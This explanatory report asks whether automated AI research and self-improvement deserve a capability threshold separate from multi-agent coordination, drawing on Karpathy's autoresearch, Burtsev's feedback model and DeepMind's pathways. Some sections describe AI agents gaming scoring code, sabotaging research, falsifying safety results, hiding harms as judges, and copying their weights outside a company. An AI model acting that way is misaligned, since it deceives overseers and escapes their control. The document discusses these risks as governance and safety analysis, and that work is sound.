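# Automated AI research and self-improvement as a capability threshold separate from multi-agent coordination

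## What automated AI research and multi-agent coordination are

Automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, with or without people directing them. Multi-agent coordination means several AI agents dividing a task, exchanging information and combining their results. The task can be anything, such as a travel booking, a legal search or a training experiment. Developers often build the two together because a research project splits easily into pieces that different agents can take. AI companies and regulators therefore have to decide whether the ability to improve AI should have its own warning level or be grouped with the ability to coordinate agents.

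The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Nobody could try this for decades, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds fragments of it in ordinary engineering. The survey covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and puts 139 of them in a category for systems that do AI research.

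### The basic terms

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A training run sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly, until the time or budget runs out. *nanochat*, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is an example of a cheap training run. It trains a model about as able as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in around two hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $48. GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 to train.

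An agent is a model in a loop with tools. It reads files or results, takes an action such as editing code or running a command, receives the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is called only once.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, so evaluators often combine several into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. nanochat's CORE score is a small index that combines 22 evaluations, according to *Leaderboard and optimization*, a guide to the project. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines benchmark results into a single score for each of the leading commercial models.

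A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires new safeguards or decisions. The level need not be a number. An index measures ability but does not set a level at which anyone must act.

### One cycle of AI research

Much of the experimental work behind a new model consists of small trials. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same data if the adjustments to its weights shrank earlier in training. She writes code to make this change, trains a model with it, and tests the model on text that was not in its training data. If the model scores better than the unchanged version, she keeps the change, and otherwise she discards it. The changes she keeps are used to train the next model, which is often larger. Ideas are tested on small models first because a failed trial there uses much less computing power.

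Software has automated parts of this cycle for years. AutoML, a family of methods for automating machine learning, trains and scores many variants and picks the best one, but typically from options a person defined beforehand. A coding assistant writes the code and leaves the rest to the researcher. A system designs, runs and evaluates training when it handles the whole middle of the cycle. It proposes a change, writes the code, launches the run, reads the score, keeps or discards the change, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

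An agent in *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on post-training (the further training that a language model receives after its first pass over general text), used an evaluation to redesign its training. Twelve hours into one run, it compared the model's answers before training with its answers after 25 steps. When the model always took its most likely next word, its answers still repeated themselves and hit the length limit. The training so far had used only answers with some randomness in the choice of words, so the agent wrote a new training loop in which a quarter of the answers used the most likely word throughout, and trained again. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents, the agent also controls the budget. It has eight Nvidia A100 chips and a time limit, and it decides how to divide the hours between training and validation and when to stop and request an evaluation.

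Passing the change on to the next model is the step that could turn a research tool into recursive self-improvement, a process in which gains in AI ability increase the rate or quality of further AI development over successive generations. Researchers use the term freely. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) covers 114 studies in which researchers ran an improvement loop and reported a result, and in 90 of them they called their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a different survey from the one by Chen and colleagues with the same main title. Under their test, repeated optimisation counts only if a gain strengthens the system's capacity to produce the next one.

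### A worked example: autoresearch

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a project called autoresearch in March 2026. It is small enough to describe whole. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, built it around three files:

- `train.py` contains the model, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it, from the number of layers to the optimiser itself.
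- `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and the code that computes the score. The agent may not touch it.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. A person writes it.

Any capable coding agent can do the work; Karpathy suggests Claude or Codex. Every training run lasts five minutes regardless of what the agent has changed, so it can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

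The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb: the average number of bits that the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. Better prediction needs fewer bits, so lower is better. To compute it, the evaluation code adds up the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy) over the held-back text, then divides by the length of that text in bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2:

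$$\text{val\_bpb} = \frac{\text{total cross-entropy}}{\text{bytes} \times \ln 2}$$

Counting bytes, and not the word fragments that a model actually reads, keeps the score comparable between models with different vocabularies.

The rule for keeping a change fits in one line. Write $P_{t-1}$ for the current training script, $\Delta P_t$ for the proposed edit and $L$ for the score. The agent keeps the edit if and only if

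$$L(P_{t-1} + \Delta P_t) < L(P_{t-1})$$

and otherwise goes back to the script as it was. Each accepted edit becomes the base for the next, so the agent climbs along a single path. An edit that hurts at first and would have paid off three edits later is lost.

The lock on `prepare.py` matters because an agent that could rewrite the scoring code could lower its score without improving anything. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reuses the task with instructions that explicitly forbid changing the time limit or the scoring function. So a person chose the data, the time limit, and how to measure improvement before the agent began.

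*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of just under 3%. *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle*, a trade-press account, reports that the agent found these improvements on a 12-layer model and that Karpathy then applied all 20 to a 24-layer model. With them, the larger model needed 11% less training time to match GPT-2's CORE score.

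Karpathy's figures are consistent with this. The *nanochat* leaderboard lists a record of 2.02 hours on 4 March 2026, before the agent's changes, and in a Hacker News exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026) he gives 1.8 hours as the starting point of the next round, a cut of 10.9%. The agent had worked to lower a different metric on a smaller model, so it is unlikely that it had merely found a quirk in its own test.

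Karpathy had thought the project was fairly well tuned by hand, but some of what the agent found was his own mistakes. It corrected badly set optimiser parameters and the schedule for weight decay (a pressure that keeps weights small), which he had never tuned. In the next round the time fell again, from 1.8 to 1.65 hours, and this time some of the gain came from new architecture code. But Karpathy had first edited `program.md` to tell the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project with a similar aim. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar pattern in about 10,000 runs by coding agents on a related training contest. Its agents were very good at tuning and at combining known methods, but they needed records set by humans to keep improving, and people still helped most by choosing the question.

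Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that older automated searches were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has internet access. *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026), which applies the same loop to an image model for finding solar panels, partly supports the critics. It describes the loop as close to a search over settings, except that nobody has to list the possible changes in advance.

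Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this dispute in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave nine search methods the same 24 hours of GPU training time on Karpathy's task, three times each, from a starting score of about 0.991 (lower is better). The best standard optimiser averaged 0.9768. An agent that edited the code freely reached 0.9814 with a mid-sized open model and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading commercial model of early 2026. The difference between the Opus agent and the best standard optimiser is about a tenth of the spread between repeats, so the two effectively tied. The standard optimisers also had some help, because the researchers had set the range for each of the 14 settings. The best score, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 took over from a standard optimiser on some of the trials. These results suggest that autoresearch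 is unremarkable as a search method, but it is still of interest because one agent covered so many steps of the cycle without a person.

As Kahn points out, the agent adjusted a much smaller model rather than itself, and that model's training code ran to 630 lines, while the code behind a frontier model is orders of magnitude longer. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists autoresearch among anecdotes of agents contributing to AI R&D on their own, and treating it as an anecdote seems right for one researcher's project. Karpathy expects every leading lab to do the same at scale, with a swarm of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones. He wants the next version to resemble a research community instead of "a single PhD student".

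### How agents work together

When several agents work together, someone has to decide which agent does what, which parts of the others' work each agent can read, and how to combine their work into a single result. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with two kinds of group on the same version of the autoresearch task.

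One group had three worker agents and a coordinator agent. Without exchanging messages, the workers each proposed an edit to a private copy of the training script, and each edited script then had its own training run. If more than one beat the current version, the coordinator tried to merge the winning edits into a single script. The system accepted the merged script only if it scored better than the best individual edit. This check is needed because two changes that help separately can cancel out or clash.

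The agents in the other group had specialist roles but no coordinator. One specialised in architecture, one in the optimiser and its schedule, and one in efficiency and memory. They took turns editing a shared copy of the training script, going round twice, and each left a short note explaining its reasoning for the next. Training began only after all six turns, and a separate engineer agent stepped in if the script crashed. In all the designs, the agents could also communicate without messages by reading a common file of what had worked and what had failed.

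Over 50 rounds of five-minute runs, the coordinated workers found seven improvements and the specialists found three. The workers kept tuning the same setting. The specialists changed several parts of the model at once and broke the script more often, because each was editing code that another had just changed. Shen and colleagues used one consumer graphics card and modest models, and they present the results as a comparison of structures, not as evidence of the best achievable performance.

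### Two properties that vary independently

None of this machinery is specific to AI research, and AI research does not require it. Four systems make the point.

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's software for generating web pages. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the agent's many small optimisations made Liquid 53% faster. Lütke used Karpathy's method, in which one coding agent runs experiment after experiment, but to improve web software rather than an AI model. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which Shen and colleagues describe, has four agents, for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. It ran for 417 hours at a cost of $186,000 and produced 166 papers. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), by contrast, describes a group of specialist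 agents that edit training recipes, including one for a 12-layer nanochat model, and later trials build on the findings of earlier ones. People fix the scoring beforehand and do not intervene during the run.

The table below is original to this report. "Successor model" means a later model in the same line whose training uses the agents' output. It does not have to be a successor to those agents.

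| | Output enters a successor model | Output does not enter a successor model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | autoresearch (Karpathy): edits found on a 12-layer nanochat model go into a 24-layer one | Lütke's variant of autoresearch (Willison): faster web-page software |
| Many agents | Specialist agents on nanochat (*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*): edits go into later training runs | FARS (Shen and colleagues): research papers |

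The specialist agents fit their column least well, because the later models there are further trials in the same experiment, not a new release. FARS could also change columns without any change to its code. If a developer used a finding from one of the 166 papers to train a model, FARS's output would have entered a successor. A system's column depends on what people or other programs do with its results, not on how many agents it was built with.

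## The case that self-improvement is a separate threshold

The oldest argument for treating self-improvement as a special ability requires only one machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

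Good's argument doesn't depend on several machines working together. He expected the machine to work in parallel because a brain does, but the parallel parts were artificial neurons inside a single machine.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument as a series of premises: people will build human-level AI, someone will extend it beyond the most intelligent human, and that AI will soon lead to AI that is far more intelligent still. Good's reasoning supports the last step because it gives a reason to think that each machine can design a more intelligent one, but it doesn't establish how much more intelligent. Suppose the second machine is 20% more capable than the first, the third is 10% more capable than the second, the fourth is 5% more capable than the third, and the gain keeps halving. The machines would keep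 improving forever, but none would reach 1.5 times the ability of the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later recast Good's claim as a question about how fast intelligence grows when it is reinvested in making more intelligence.

Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines of the same intelligence run faster and faster. Either could happen without the other. In a footnote, he added AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's idea of a "population explosion", in which the number of artificial AI researchers grows rapidly. A developer that runs a thousand copies of one agent adds researchers without making them any better.

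*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, makes a version of this argument. It estimates that better chips multiply the computing power available for AI by about 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3, or roughly tenfold together. It names recursive self-improvement as the one factor that could in principle make this yearly multiplier keep growing, and lists large groups of cooperating agents as a different route to superintelligence. It also calls sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-curve.

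People who want a separate threshold give four reasons. AI research improves the ability to do AI research. Speeding it up makes other dangerous abilities arrive sooner. The research happens inside a company before any release. It can also pass flaws from one model to the next while people understand less and less of the work.

### Research ability that produces more research ability

A gain in web software leaves the agent that found it exactly as able as before, while a gain in AI training can make the next agent a better researcher. Whether that matters depends on how much of the gain comes back. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a single developer as a whole, including its people and computers as well as its AI systems. The model has six quantities:

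- $x$ is AI research ability. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen.
- $r$ is the baseline rate of research, which rises with more staff, money or computing power.
- $f(x)$ is how much progress a given amount of research yields at ability $x$. It falls as the easier improvements run out.
- $\sigma$ (sigma), the hardening, is how quickly $f$ falls as ability rises: $\sigma = -\,d\ln f/dx$.
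- $a$, the recursive gain, is how much a small rise in ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- $\chi$ (chi), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gain that survives the development pipeline. Some of it disappears because results fail testing, cannot run safely or never make it into the next model.

It is easiest to leave out delays at first. The speed of progress $v$ is then

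$$v = \frac{dx}{dt} = r\,f(x)\,e^{\Phi(x)}, \qquad \frac{d\Phi}{dx} = \chi a$$

where $e^{\Phi}$ is the multiplier that AI's help puts on research. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $x$, with $r$ held fixed, gives

$$\frac{d\ln v}{dx} = \chi a - \sigma$$

So progress speeds up as ability rises if $\chi a$ is greater than $\sigma$, and slows down if it is smaller. Burtsev writes the comparison as a ratio, the reproduction number:

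$$R_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

(His conclusion gives it as $\chi/a\sigma$, which contradicts his derivation.) The name recalls a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. When the number is above 1, each gain in research ability produces more further gain than rising difficulty takes away. Because $x$ is a logarithm, the cost of research tasks then falls faster than exponentially.

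In practice an improvement takes time to return, because someone or something has to train it into a successor first. Burtsev handles this by following a small amount of extra ability, $\xi$, through a development cycle of length $\tau$:

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + v\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau)$$

The first term on the right is how much the extra ability slows further progress, because the remaining problems are harder. The second is how much it speeds progress up one cycle later. If the second effect is larger, the extra ability grows, and otherwise it fades. The delay changes how fast it grows or fades, but not which of the two happens.

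For a worked example, take Burtsev's assumption that $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$. Today's ability is $x = 0$, and $x = 1$ is the most that the current approach to AI can ever reach. Let $a = 3$ and $\chi = 0.8$. These two values are illustrative. Nobody has measured either of them, and Burtsev says that direct evidence does not pin down the recursive gain or the shape of the hardening. With these values,

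$$R_{AI} = \frac{0.8 \times 3}{2/(1-x)} = 1.2\,(1-x)$$

The speeds in the table follow from the growth equation with no delay, counting today's speed as 1.

| Ability $x$ | Hardening $\sigma$ | $R_{AI}$ | Speed with AI feedback | Speed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Self-amplification ends about a sixth of the way to the limit, and at its fastest, progress is only 4% faster than today, which would be very hard to notice. Feedback can still be important when $R_{AI}$ is below 1. By $x = 0.5$, $R_{AI}$ is down to 0.6, but progress is more than three times as fast as it would have been without feedback.

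Burtsev's simulations, which include a half-year delay and let $\chi$ rise with ability, show the same thing. He places human-level AI at $x = 0.5$ and superintelligence at $x = 0.8$, and sets the pace so that without feedback they arrive after 24 and 96 years. With $a = 0.5$, $R_{AI}$ never reaches 1, but superintelligence still comes about 22 years sooner. With $a = 15$, the gap between the two milestones shrinks from 72 years to less than half a year. He presents these results as demonstrations of what different assumptions lead to, not as forecasts.

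The best reply is that feedback is common and usually runs out. Two researchers at METR (2026), summarising *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists, list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. Developers could run short of data, computing power for training or running models, or capacity for experiments. AI could also become good at improving algorithms without becoming good at the rest of the work. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve, which is close to Burtsev's $a$. So the formal argument shows what condition would make self-improvement special, but not that the condition holds today.

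Burtsev's model also complicates the case for a separate capability threshold, because such a threshold is based on a level of ability, which $R_{AI}$ does not track. In the example, $R_{AI}$ is above 1 for the weaker system, at $x = 0$, and below 1 for the stronger one, at $x = 0.5$. Burtsev acknowledges that the transition depends on how development works and need not come at any particular level of capability. A developer that accepts the argument would have to monitor its whole research process as well as test the AI model.

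### More research effort raises speed but not $R_{AI}$

The baseline rate $r$ does not appear in $\chi a/\sigma$. If a developer doubles its research effort while AI ability stays the same, $v$ doubles, and so do both terms in the equation for $\xi$. Rising difficulty then reduces the extra ability twice as fast, and feedback adds to it twice as fast, so the balance between them is unchanged. In the table, every speed would double and the $R_{AI}$ column would not change. The developer would reach $x = 0.17$, where self-amplification stops, in half the time.

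A delay also limits how much extra effort can speed up growth, because an improvement can't help with research until the successor that contains it exists. For a fixed $R_{AI}$ above 1, Burtsev shows that the growth rate of the extra ability approaches $\ln R_{AI}/\tau$ as research gets faster. If $R_{AI}$ stayed at 1.2 and the cycle took half a year, the extra ability could grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year.

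Burtsev does not model the number of agents that a developer runs, so applying the model to groups of agents is an inference. Extra copies of the same agent seem to add effort without changing ability, in which case they raise $r$ and leave $R_{AI}$ unchanged. Coordination would then speed up the research loop, but only an improvement in what the loop feeds back into research would make it self-sustaining. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping the two thresholds separate. In practice, both changes can happen at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading lab will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI, and that these workers will also become more capable every month. That would add effort and change $x$ at the same time.

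The inference fails if coordination changes $a$ or $\chi$. Agents that check each other's results could raise $\chi$ by letting more good ideas through to the next model. Too many proposals could also lower it because, as Burtsev points out, human review and experimental capacity can become bottlenecks as the volume rises. The number of agents may also depend on earlier improvements. Genewein and colleagues note that progress in AI research lets developers run more AI systems as well as better ones, and agents gained this way are part of the feedback, not the baseline. Burtsev's extension to several developers makes self-improvement even harder to separate from coordination, since sharing improvements can push the group above 1 when each member is below it.

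### Other dangerous abilities arrive sooner

An AI system that is good at breaking into computers poses one particular danger, but a system that speeds up AI research could bring about that ability sooner, along with every other ability that better AI would have. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policy. They use the term "adaptation lag" for the problem of safety measures and governments falling behind abilities that change quickly.

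Proponents of a separate threshold say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. At today's pace, a developer has to start work on a two-year safeguard when the dangerous ability is two years away. If research became four times faster, the developer would have to start when the ability was eight years away at today's pace, and few people could say that early what the safeguard was for.

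Others expect the effects to spread well beyond AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that abundant machine intelligence could greatly boost other technologies if people used it throughout the economy. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect systems that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

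The gains might, however, stay inside AI research. The METR researchers list R&D-specific abilities among the reasons an acceleration could fizzle out. An agent that is excellent at tuning training runs may know nothing useful about viruses. But the agent's own skills don't have to transfer. Karpathy's agent made a small language model quicker to train, and a developer that got a similar saving on a large general model could use it to make that model better at everything. The need to work in the physical world is a greater obstacle. Anthropic writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". That should slow biology and manufacturing much more than cyberattacks, where nearly all of the work is software.

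A threshold for AI research could serve as an early warning for other dangerous abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons. It may seem redundant, because those abilities have their own thresholds, which would still apply if the abilities arrived early. But a threshold that a model crosses on the day it becomes dangerous is of little use if the safeguard takes another two years. This argument therefore supports setting the AI research threshold well before the research becomes fast.

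### The work happens before any release

Many AI safety rules take effect when a company releases a model, which makes sense for products that mainly endanger their users. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives three ways in which a powerful model can harm the public without being released. Someone can steal its weights, employees can misuse it in secret, or the model itself, working as an agent inside the company, can pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. METR notes that this last danger could arise even during training. A company can withdraw a public model or stop using it internally, but theft is unusually hard to undo, and anyone with access to the weights can take them once the model exists.

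A developer can get the full benefit of automated AI research without releasing anything. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that Anthropic and OpenAI used their Mythos and GPT-6 Astra models internally before releasing them to the public, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not publicly deployed. They conclude that rules that apply only at release do not address the risks of automated AI R&D. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British governments' AI institutes also assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track what developers were running internally.

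METR concedes that testing before release prevents many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime, and wants developers to keep doing it. A more serious objection is that this argument applies to more than AI research. Before release, a thief could also steal a model that is good at designing pathogens, or an employee could misuse it. Taken alone, the argument implies that rules should start at training or first internal use for every dangerous ability.

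Still, controlling release does less to limit a model's effect on AI research than to prevent hacking. Most people who might misuse a model for hacking are outside the company that built it, so controlling release helps a lot. The effect on AI research comes largely from the company's own staff and agents, who have the model from the start. A developer could use each model to help build the next for several generations and release only the last.

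### Flaws can pass into successors while people understand less

Someone can fix an agent's mistake in a web page, but a mistake in training data or a safety test can become part of the next model, which may then help build the one after. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic write that misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, is rare in today's models but could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

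Clymer and colleagues describe how a flaw might get through. A misaligned agent could write synthetic training data with dangerous goals embedded in it, or falsify the results of a safety experiment. Where a training method uses one AI system to judge another's behaviour, the judge could fail to report harmful behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues also include accidents, such as an agent misunderstanding its instructions. Once a flaw has reached a trained model, removing it requires retraining, and it may not be detectable.

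People are supposed to catch these problems by understanding the work, and that understanding seems to be getting weaker. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly more efficient. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. This is one person's account, but it fits Anthropic's report that human code review has become a bottleneck in its own work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is too difficult for an expert.

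One answer is to have AI do the checking too. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. That is a real help, but a reviewer that shares a flaw with the author seems unlikely to notice it. Favaro and Clark also describe a hopeful version, in which models are aligned well enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed. Whether flaws compound or die out depends on whether each generation adds more of them than people and tests remove. This is a ratio, like $R_{AI}$, and nobody has measured it.

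A group of agents writing web software can also produce more code than anyone can read, but AI research differs because the next model can inherit the result. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. These audits test the developer's staff rather than the model, which again suggests that a score for the model's ability is not enough.

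### Full automation and self-amplification are different thresholds

Full automation means that AI development continues without human researchers doing any necessary part of it. Self-amplification means that $R_{AI} > 1$. Either can happen without the other, although people often talk about self-improvement as though it began with full automation.

Two hypothetical developers at $x = 0$, where $\sigma = 2$, both have a recursive gain of 3. At the first, people choose the questions and approve every result, but they do it efficiently, so $\chi$ is 0.8 and $R_{AI}$ is 1.2. The second has no people in the loop, but many of its agents' discoveries fail when they reach a full-sized model, so $\chi$ is only 0.5 and $R_{AI}$ is 0.75. Only the developer with people in the loop is self-amplifying. Burtsev makes the general point that $\chi$ is a property of the development process, not just a measure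 of the model's autonomy.

Full automation could keep a self-amplifying process going for longer, even though it isn't what defines one. By Amdahl's law, which Favaro and Clark apply to their own company, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people keep 5% of the work and do it at the old speed, the whole process can never become more than 20 times faster, however good the AI is at the other 95%. As the process gets close to that limit, further rises in AI ability add almost no speed, so $\chi$ falls towards zero. Handing the last 5% to AI would remove the limit.

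A lot of the confusion comes from the term "recursive self-improvement." According to the METR researchers, some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark only for fully autonomous growth. The METR researchers stopped using it as a technical term. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, a question that seems hard to answer without first choosing one of these meanings.

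Clymer and colleagues come closest to separating self-improvement from automation by proposing two thresholds. A developer crosses the first when losing AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. This threshold measures automation and falls well short of full automation. The second is crossed when AI agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues say that the two thresholds need not coincide and that AI agents may never reach the second. But the second still requires both speed and little human help, so it would exclude a self-amplifying process that involved 500 expert researchers.

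The distinction matters because the arguments for a separate threshold do not all support the same one. The feedback argument concerns self-amplification. The concern about inherited flaws grows with automation, whether or not progress is speeding up. Other dangerous abilities arrive sooner whenever research gets faster, which can happen with $R_{AI}$ below 1 and people still in charge. A company can use a dangerous model internally long before it reaches either threshold. In a survey of 25 AI researchers cited by Bodkin and colleagues, 14 ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk, but researchers also doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. The best-known attempt, a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A developer could follow that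 rule, with a person approving every change, and still have an $R_{AI}$ above 1.

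## The case that coordinated agents are an equally important route

A company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, without any of them becoming more intelligent. Some researchers expect AI to become superhuman in the same way, through groups of agents in which no member improves itself or builds its successor. If they are right, a threshold that covers only self-improvement leaves out a major route to dangerous abilities.

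### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how AI might get from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). By AGI they mean roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Their bar for ASI is the performance of a large organisation: an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They describe four pathways:

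- Scaling adds computing power, model size and data.
- A paradigm shift replaces today's architectures or training methods with something new.
- Group agency combines many AGI agents into a collective that is more capable than any of them.
- Recursive improvement is the feedback loop from the previous section.

Developers can follow all four routes at once, and progress on one can help the others. Genewein and colleagues don't rank them, so calling group agency "equally important" goes further than they do.

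Division of labour is one of several reasons given for why a group of agents might outperform its members. A single model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and it may be better trained in some fields than in others. A group can split up a problem too big for any one member, give each part to the agent with the best skills or tools for it, and work on the parts at the same time.

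Agents can also communicate much faster than people. A large human organisation needs layers of managers partly because nobody can talk to ten thousand colleagues, and each layer passes on an incomplete summary. An AGI chief executive could communicate directly with virtually every employee. The employees might also be copies of the same model, which would make it easier to keep them working towards the same goal.

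Markets could coordinate agents without anyone being in charge or needing to understand the whole system. Agents would buy and sell services, and prices and auctions would direct each job to whichever agent offered the best terms. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by whether they are sealed off from the human economy or open to it. By default, we are heading toward a market that is both spontaneous and open, in which AI agents trade in the existing economy.

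How much ability any of this would add is unknown. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members with different skills. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether they can differ enough to benefit from varied skills. Specialists in today's AI groups are often the same general model with different instructions. The paper also leaves open which tasks suit groups, how the gains depend on how a group is organised, and whether the same computing power would achieve more as many agents or as one larger model.

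Still, the paper says that a large enough group of human-level AGIs would likely be superhuman, at least quantitatively. That seems right for work that splits into independent pieces. It is much less obvious for a proof or a design in which each step depends on the one before, because extra agents can't start a step until the previous one is finished.

### General ability spread across narrower agents

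The members of DeepMind's hypothetical groups are already as capable as people, but *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers weaker agents. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The group can produce the report even though no single agent has all the necessary skills.

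The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that a group is necessary. A developer could give one capable agent the search tool, the document reader and the ability to run code. As single models improve, fewer tasks will require combining several agents because no one agent has all the skills.

Tomašev and colleagues also make an economic argument, which depends less on the weaknesses of today's models. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. Shared communication standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, make them easier to connect. If connecting them stays expensive, the network of agents will remain sparse and general ability will come later, if at all. If it becomes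 nearly free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

The transition could be gradual, as agents with new skills join the network, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for narrow jobs or physical work but set the goals itself.

### An intelligence explosion made of many minds

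Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the boldest claim for groups in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think any intelligence explosion will come from billions of people interacting with even more agents, and that the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

The main evidence for this view is historical. Proponents argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

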